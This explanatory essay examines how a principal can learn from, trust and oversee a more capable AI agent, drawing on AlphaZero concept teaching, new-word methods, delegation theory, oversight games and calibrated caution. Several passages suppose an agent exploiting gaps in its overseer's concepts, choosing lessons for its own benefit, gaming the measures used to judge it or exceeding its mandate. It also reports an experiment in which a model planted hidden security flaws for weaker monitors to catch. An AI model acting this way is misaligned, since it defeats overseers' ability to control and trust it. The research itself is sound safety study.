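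Each candidate concept had to pass two tests. To test for novelty, the researchers compared AlphaZero's patterns of internal activity on human games with those on its own games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the patterns on its own games.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. At first it seldom chose the same moves as the full program in positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if the student improved more than it did after training on random positions, and most candidates failed.

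Four grandmasters, all winners of world championship titles, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. They solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They saw only the moves and lines that AlphaZero had calculated, with no explanation in words.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
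| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the evidence is thin. Each percentage comes from only a dozen or so puzzles, and the fourth player solved just one more puzzle than before. The scores also can't show whether the players had grasped concepts or had just become used to AlphaZero's style. After studying its solutions, three of the four still got more than half of the new puzzles wrong.

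Still, this is some of the best evidence that people can learn ideas from a machine that plays far better than they do. It does not show that they could learn all of its ideas, because the teachability test removed concepts that even another version of AlphaZero could not easily learn from examples. Those may include some of the most important ones.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned to play better moves but had no words for the new concepts, so they would have trouble discussing them with one another or asking the program about them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for machine concepts, just as chess players needed "fork" and "pin". A good word is specific enough to tell people something and general enough for them to reuse. People can also combine it with words they already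 know, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

A new word also avoids implying that the concept is a familiar one. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a label such as "sentiment<sub>M</sub>", with M for machine, would remind people that the network's concept may differ from theirs.

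Their method adds an invented word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents every word as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the list for the new word until prompts containing it produce the desired kind of answer. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the word.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this with Gemma, a small language model from Google. Two of their new words each taught the model a human concept. The first was for meeting a required length. When they asked in ordinary English for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never complied, but with the new word it often did. The second was for variety, which they tested by having Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within 10 attempts 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even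 100 attempts succeeded only about 20% of the time. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

A third word went in the other direction, from the machine to people. The researchers had Gemma write several answers to each request and score them itself. They then trained a word, here called "good<sub>M</sub>", on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for an "extremely good<sub>M</sub>" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote one in rich, effusive language. When asked for an "extremely not good<sub>M</sub>" one, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers, so the word seems to have captured part of Gemma's standard for a good answer. The effect on the scores was modest, with Gemma giving its "extremely good<sub>M</sub>" answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the others 3.2.

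In a follow-up later in 2025, Hewitt and three co-authors trained words for concepts such as flattery, short answers and wrong answers, then asked the model what each word meant. They tested each explanation by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and checking whether it had the same effect. Many did, but sometimes the model gave a synonym that had the right effect on it and made no sense to people. For a word that stood for very short answers, it suggested "lack", and asking for a "lack" answer produced a shorter one.

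This is a small example of the problem the direct translator faces. The model's answer was accurate in the sense that it worked, but it would have misled anyone who took "lack" in its ordinary sense. The experimenters could resolve this because they knew what the word stood for. In most of the experiments, they had chosen a familiar concept in advance. Only "good<sub>M</sub>" started from the model's own judgements, and even that was fairly easy to describe.

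Hewitt and colleagues expect machines that surpass people to diverge from human concepts, since such machines can by definition do things that people do not yet know how to do. Others think that larger models, trained on ever more human writing, will come to share human concepts, which would make new words unnecessary. Research on chess gives some support to Hewitt and colleagues. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, which process a position first, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strong play. This suggests that the network moves away from human concepts as it works towards a move, although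 the concepts may also survive in a form that the researchers' method does not detect.

Another objection is that a long enough description in ordinary words could express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true but consider such descriptions too cumbersome for regular use. They also acknowledge that having a word for something doesn't mean understanding it. A word helps most when the concept lies just beyond what the learner already knows.

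Even a partly understood word could help a principal, as "quantum computer" helped Halpern and Piermont's buyer. She could ask the agent whether a plan has the property the word describes, or forbid plans that have it. But if only the agent can tell whether the word applies, she must still rely on the agent's honesty.

### What a good student may still miss

Chess is an unusually easy subject for this kind of teaching. The rules are fixed, every game has a clear result, and a grandmaster who chooses a move can find out within moments what a stronger player would have done. If an agent instead taught a government a new concept for designing pensions, officials might have to wait 30 years to see whether they had understood it, and by then many other things would have affected the result. The four grandmasters were also about as close to AlphaZero's level as people get, while most principals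 know much less about the agent's work.

The principal may also learn only a simplified version of a concept. That is often good enough, as it is for students who learn that planets move in ellipses, but it is riskier when she uses the concept to judge the agent's plans. Suppose that, using her version of "safe", she wrongly approves 5% of the plans that look attractive to the agent. If the agent considers 100 such plans and her mistakes are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that she would wrongly approve at least one. An agent that wants her approval more than her safety needs to find only one such plan, and it can do so more easily the better it understands how her concept differs from its own.

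The agent can also influence the principal by choosing which concepts to teach her. If it has ten concepts to teach and she has time for three, it can choose from 120 sets of three. An honest agent would choose the set that improves her decisions most, while a self-interested one would choose the set that makes her most likely to decide in its favour, much as Auster and Pavoni's manager revealed some machines and hid others.

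AlphaZero had no such influence over its students. Its objective does not depend on what people know about chess, and the researchers chose the lessons by examining its internal activity. A principal can copy this arrangement by letting someone other than the agent decide what she should learn. That person does not need to know the concepts beforehand, but needs some measure of which ones matter, which in chess was whether they led to better moves. In a field where only the agent can tell a better decision from a worse one, the person choosing the lessons would have to ask the agent which concepts matter.

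## When should the principal delegate anyway, and on what terms?

A principal rarely has the option of a perfect agent. People pay financial advisers whose fees they resent, and consult doctors who give their case less thought than they would like. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when an imperfect agent is good enough if the principal is unsure how skilled the agent is and what the agent wants.

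### Comparing his mistakes with hers

Suppose the principal faces a series of offers that she can accept or refuse. She makes a mistake when she accepts an offer that costs her money or refuses one that would have paid, and the amount at stake measures the size of the mistake. She should delegate if

expected loss from the agent's mistakes ≤ expected loss from her own mistakes,

where her own values and beliefs determine both losses.

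In one of the paper's examples, the principal may open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she decides alone, she always opens it and earns 2 on average. The agent can learn one value that the box does not contain before he decides. But opening the box also gives him either a private benefit of 4 or a private cost of 3, with equal probability. If he gets the benefit, he always opens the box, which wastes his knowledge. If he bears the cost, he opens it only when he has ruled out −5, so he too often leaves a good box shut. She should therefore decide for herself. If the private benefit and cost were each 0.5 instead, he would leave the box shut only when he had ruled out 8, and she should delegate.

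| Who decides | Expected loss from mistakes | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| An agent with a benefit of 4 or a cost of 3 | 1.75 | 1.92 |
| An agent with a benefit or cost of 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.33 |

The second agent still doesn't share her aims, but the difference is too small to change any of his choices. If she cannot tell which agent she has, she should delegate if there is at least a 20% chance that he is the second.

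The range of decisions open to the agent also matters. In another example, he shares the principal's beliefs and aims, but he can open five boxes and she can open only three of them. If each available box is equally likely to come up, she earns 0.67 on average by herself and 1.9 through him, so she would gain even if he charged her 1.

Greater reach can also make delegation much more dangerous. Suppose that each time the agent with the small bias decides, he causes her a loss of 100 with probability p. Delegating is then worthwhile only if 2.33(1 − p) − 100p ≥ 2, so p can be at most about 1 in 300.

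Trusting an agent with every possible decision is far more demanding. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the agent shares the principal's aims, she must "totally trust" him, meaning that whenever she learns he expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she must also expect it to be worth at least that much. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if his aims may differ from hers, learning what he believes and wants would have to lead her to adopt his preferences in every case.

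Limited trust is much easier to justify than full trust. Suppose a forecaster says 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it is going to stay dry. The principal knows this but does not see his forecasts. She can let him decide on any simple bet that pays if it rains, because he will choose at least as well as she would. But suppose another bet applies only on days when he says 60%, and it wins $10 if it rains and loses $90 if it does not. She would take this bet because it always rains on those days, but he would refuse it because he thinks the chance of rain is only 60%. She can therefore trust him with simple bets on rain, but not with all bets.

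The criterion is a sound way to weigh skill against bias, but to use it the principal must estimate what the agent could do and how often. If she has never thought of a possible disaster, she in effect sets its probability at zero. She therefore needs terms that protect her even when her estimates are wrong.

### Terms that ask little of her

The principal can start by limiting what the agent controls. An investor who gives her manager 1% of her savings can lose only that 1%, as long as he cannot borrow in her name. This cap works even if she doesn't know what might go wrong. If she also restricts his actions, it is safer to list the permitted actions than the forbidden ones.

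She can also insist on steps that she can reverse. If undoing the harm in the earlier example cut her loss from 100 to 5, the agent could go wrong once in 22 decisions and still be worth using. That limit is also easier to test. About 65 decisions without harm would give her 95% confidence that he meets it, whereas the limit of 1 in 300 would take about 900. These figures assume that his errors are independent, that she notices them, and that he does not behave well just to pass the test. Herrmann and colleagues likewise consider trial and error less suitable as the stakes rise.

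A right to refuse is simple for the principal to use, because she can turn down a plan without finding the flaw in it. But she needs an acceptable fallback, and the agent has to consult her before acting.

### Giving the agent a reason to ask

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study when an AI agent would consult a person voluntarily. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. She can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee.

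The main theorem says that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, the person does not lose by it. It rests on two assumptions:

- The game is a "potential game". There is a single shared quantity, the potential, and whenever one player alone changes strategy, it changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff.
- Asking is a burden. Apart from any change in the potential, the person is never worse off when the agent asks less.

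If the agent gains by acting, the potential must have risen. The person's payoff is the potential plus a remainder, and by the second assumption the remainder does not fall, so her payoff cannot fall either.

The theorem follows largely from its assumptions. The easiest way to satisfy them is to give the agent and the person the same reward, and the theorem then reduces to the claim that what is good for one is good for the other. A weaker version allows their payoffs to differ by up to δ. Any change from asking to acting that gains the agent more than 2δ then also benefits the person.

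A second theorem uses a shared reward that penalizes every action on a list of unsafe ones, and slightly penalizes asking and overseeing. People have to write the list. If the two players can avoid all the listed actions, they can do so with as little asking and overseeing as possible. Neither player can then reduce the asking or overseeing further without risking a listed action.

Overman and Bayati tested this in a simulated grid. After an agent had learned an efficient route to a goal, they put lava across it. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but did not know the way, so when it stepped in, it picked a random move that avoided the lava. After training, the agent asked for help near the lava, mostly acted alone elsewhere, and reached the goal without touching any lava. In more realistic tests, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, a language model also played the overseer.

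The grid result is encouraging because the overseer was worse at the task than the agent. But the overseer knew what lava was, and the reward penalised touching it. If nobody had thought of lava, the agent would have had no reason to ask.

### Caution that rises after losses

A principal may not know in advance how cautious to be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the level of caution as results come in. At each step, the agent proposes several actions and scores them by its own standards. Overseers, which may be weaker AI models, score the same actions and a harmless fallback, such as doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the fallback. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

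agent's score − λ × penalty,

where λ is the level of caution. After each step, λ changes by η × (loss − α). The loss is a number from 0 to 1, α is the average loss the principal will tolerate, and η determines how fast the system reacts.

Suppose α is 5% and η is 0.3. A loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless steps cancel one loss, and one loss in 20 steps is a rate of 5%, which equals α.

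The theorem says that after T steps the average loss is at most

α + [(λ<sub>safe</sub> − λ<sub>0</sub>)/η + 1] / T,

where λ<sub>0</sub> is the starting level of caution and λ<sub>safe</sub> is a level at which the system always chooses the fallback. If these are 0 and 3, the limit is 16% after 100 steps and 6% after 1,100. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. But it assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that a harmless fallback is always available, that every other action changes at least one overseer's score, and that the principal sees the loss after each step. A limited delay in seeing losses weakens the guarantee only slightly.

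In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 programming problems. The researchers told it to hide a security flaw in about half of its most thorough patches. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch, and the least thorough patch was the fallback.

| Rule | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
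| Tolerate 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Tolerate 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the share of flawed patches close to or below the target, but its caution substantially reduced the number of problems solved. With a 5% target, the system solved only slightly more problems than it would have with the fallback alone. The comparison with no oversight somewhat exaggerates the reduction, because a patch could count as a solution and still contain a planted flaw.

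The guarantee covers only the average loss, so a system could cause a disaster on its first day and still meet the target in the long run. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. The guarantee also depends on the principal noticing harm. Each time she overlooks a loss, λ falls and the system takes more risks.

### Trusting an agent that sees the problem differently

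The forecaster and the principal disagreed about probabilities, but both thought in terms of rain. In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Schachter (2002) consider a principal and an agent that frame the problem differently. Their main case is a person using a device that can sense and do only a few things. They identify conditions necessary for trust between the two and prove by construction that it is always possible to create these conditions.

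A principal can trust an agent that does not share her concepts. A thermostat, for example, has no concept of comfort or heating bills, but if it affects its owner only through the temperature and the hours the boiler runs, she can choose settings that make it serve her well.

She can do this because she understands more than the thermostat does, and can check that it has no other effect she cares about. With a far more intelligent agent, she understands less than the agent does. Shapiro and Schachter's result therefore helps her less than it first seems to, although it shows that different ways of framing a problem do not by themselves rule out trust.

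### Delegating public decisions

When a government delegates, other people bear many of the losses. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost.

*Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (Young, Bullock and Lecy, 2019) matches the use of AI to how much discretion, or judgement, a task requires of an official. Issuing parking tickets requires little, so automation is appropriate. A police officer at a domestic dispute has many more possible responses. When tasks are less structured, data are scarce or outcomes are hard to define, Young and colleagues see AI as a support for the official's decision. They propose judging each use by its effectiveness, efficiency, equity, manageability and political feasibility.

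They thought it was unclear how much discretion a task must require before people do it better than AI. That threshold changes as AI improves. If a system outperformed officials even at the least structured tasks, effectiveness would no longer be a reason to leave those tasks to people, but concerns about equity and legitimacy could remain.

The philosopher David Estlund gives one such reason. As Rost recounts, Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer from someone's superior knowledge that they have a right to rule. A dietician may know best what her neighbours should eat, but that does not entitle her to decide what they eat. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court made a similar distinction about a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Judges could consult its score, with warnings about its limits, but the score could not determine the sentence.

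This division between advice and authority works only while the judge can form her own opinion. An accountable institution has to reveal its reasoning, justify it to somebody and face consequences for failure. Rost argues that such accountability requires "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. If nobody can follow an agent's reasoning even with full access to it, its justifications mean little, and people may not know when to impose consequences.

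People could instead judge the agent by its record, as a patient judges a doctor whose reasoning she cannot follow. Rost thinks this is the most promising basis for giving AI legitimate authority. But a far more capable agent could influence the measures people use to judge it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still reflected what people valued.

Limits on the agent's authority may also erode, and Rost describes three ways this could happen. Legislatures may hand over more areas because the agent did well in the first one. The agent may exceed its mandate in a crisis, and people may approve afterwards because it succeeded. Or it may claim a neighbouring area that is hard to separate from its own. Ancient Rome gave its dictators six months at most, and Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days, as soon as he had dealt with the crisis. Later emergency powers, however,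 have often stayed in force after the emergency ended.

#### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies argued publicly about such limits in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

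Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios report, says he opposes handing government over to AI but thinks more autonomy is clearly desirable in many cases, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

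Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

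None of these executives publicly favours letting AI govern, but Amodei's line between governing and doing tasks may not hold. Setting interest rates is both a task and part of governing, and each of Rost's three kinds of erosion could turn a series of useful tasks into something like government. Amodei's examples are easier cases because people can count crashes and run drug trials. A better line might therefore depend on whether people can judge the results without relying on the agent.

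### Do such limits protect her where it matters?

A principal writes limits in terms she understands, so those limits may miss a danger that only the agent can see. The eleventh-century householder could cap what he spends on his air conditioner and reserve the right to remove it, but neither term would help him if poisonous refrigerant leaked overnight. The spending cap doesn't limit harm to his health, and if he removed the air conditioner, he could check only whether the things he knows about were back as they were.

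Some limits do better because they respond to change in general. The penalty in Overman and Bayati's later method builds on attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that greatly alter an agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. Such actions will probably also affect what the principal cares about. Russell's imaginary catalyst, which removes a quarter of the oxygen from the air, would interfere with almost any goal, so an overseer that scored its effect on farming or sport might object without having thought about oxygen.

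This works only if the overseers can predict the effect, and it works less well for harms that leave most things unchanged. Suppose the agent scores a harmful action 1 point above the fallback, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by only 0.01. Then λ would have to reach 100 to prevent the action. At that level, the system would also reject most of the agent's useful actions.

Tight limits can waste much of the agent's ability. Rost points out that an agent whose advantage comes from reasoning people cannot follow would lose that advantage if it had to reason only in human terms. But a principal can often limit what the agent does without limiting how it thinks. Lean accepts a correct proof however the agent found it, and a drug trial can test a molecule without anyone knowing why the agent chose it. Such limits waste less of the agent's ability, but the principal can use them only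 where she can test the result.

Elsewhere, the right amount of caution depends heavily on what happens if she refuses. In the box example, delegating gains her 0.33 on average, so even a small risk of losing 100 is a good reason to decline. But a patient whose disease kills nine people in ten should prefer a treatment she cannot understand, even one with a 50% chance of killing her, if it otherwise cures her.

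A principal can also lose a good fallback by delegating for too long. If her staff forget how to do the work, or she dismisses them, she loses more by refusing the agent's next proposal, and she may accept plans she would once have turned down. It can therefore be worth paying to keep some people in practice, even while the agent does the work better.
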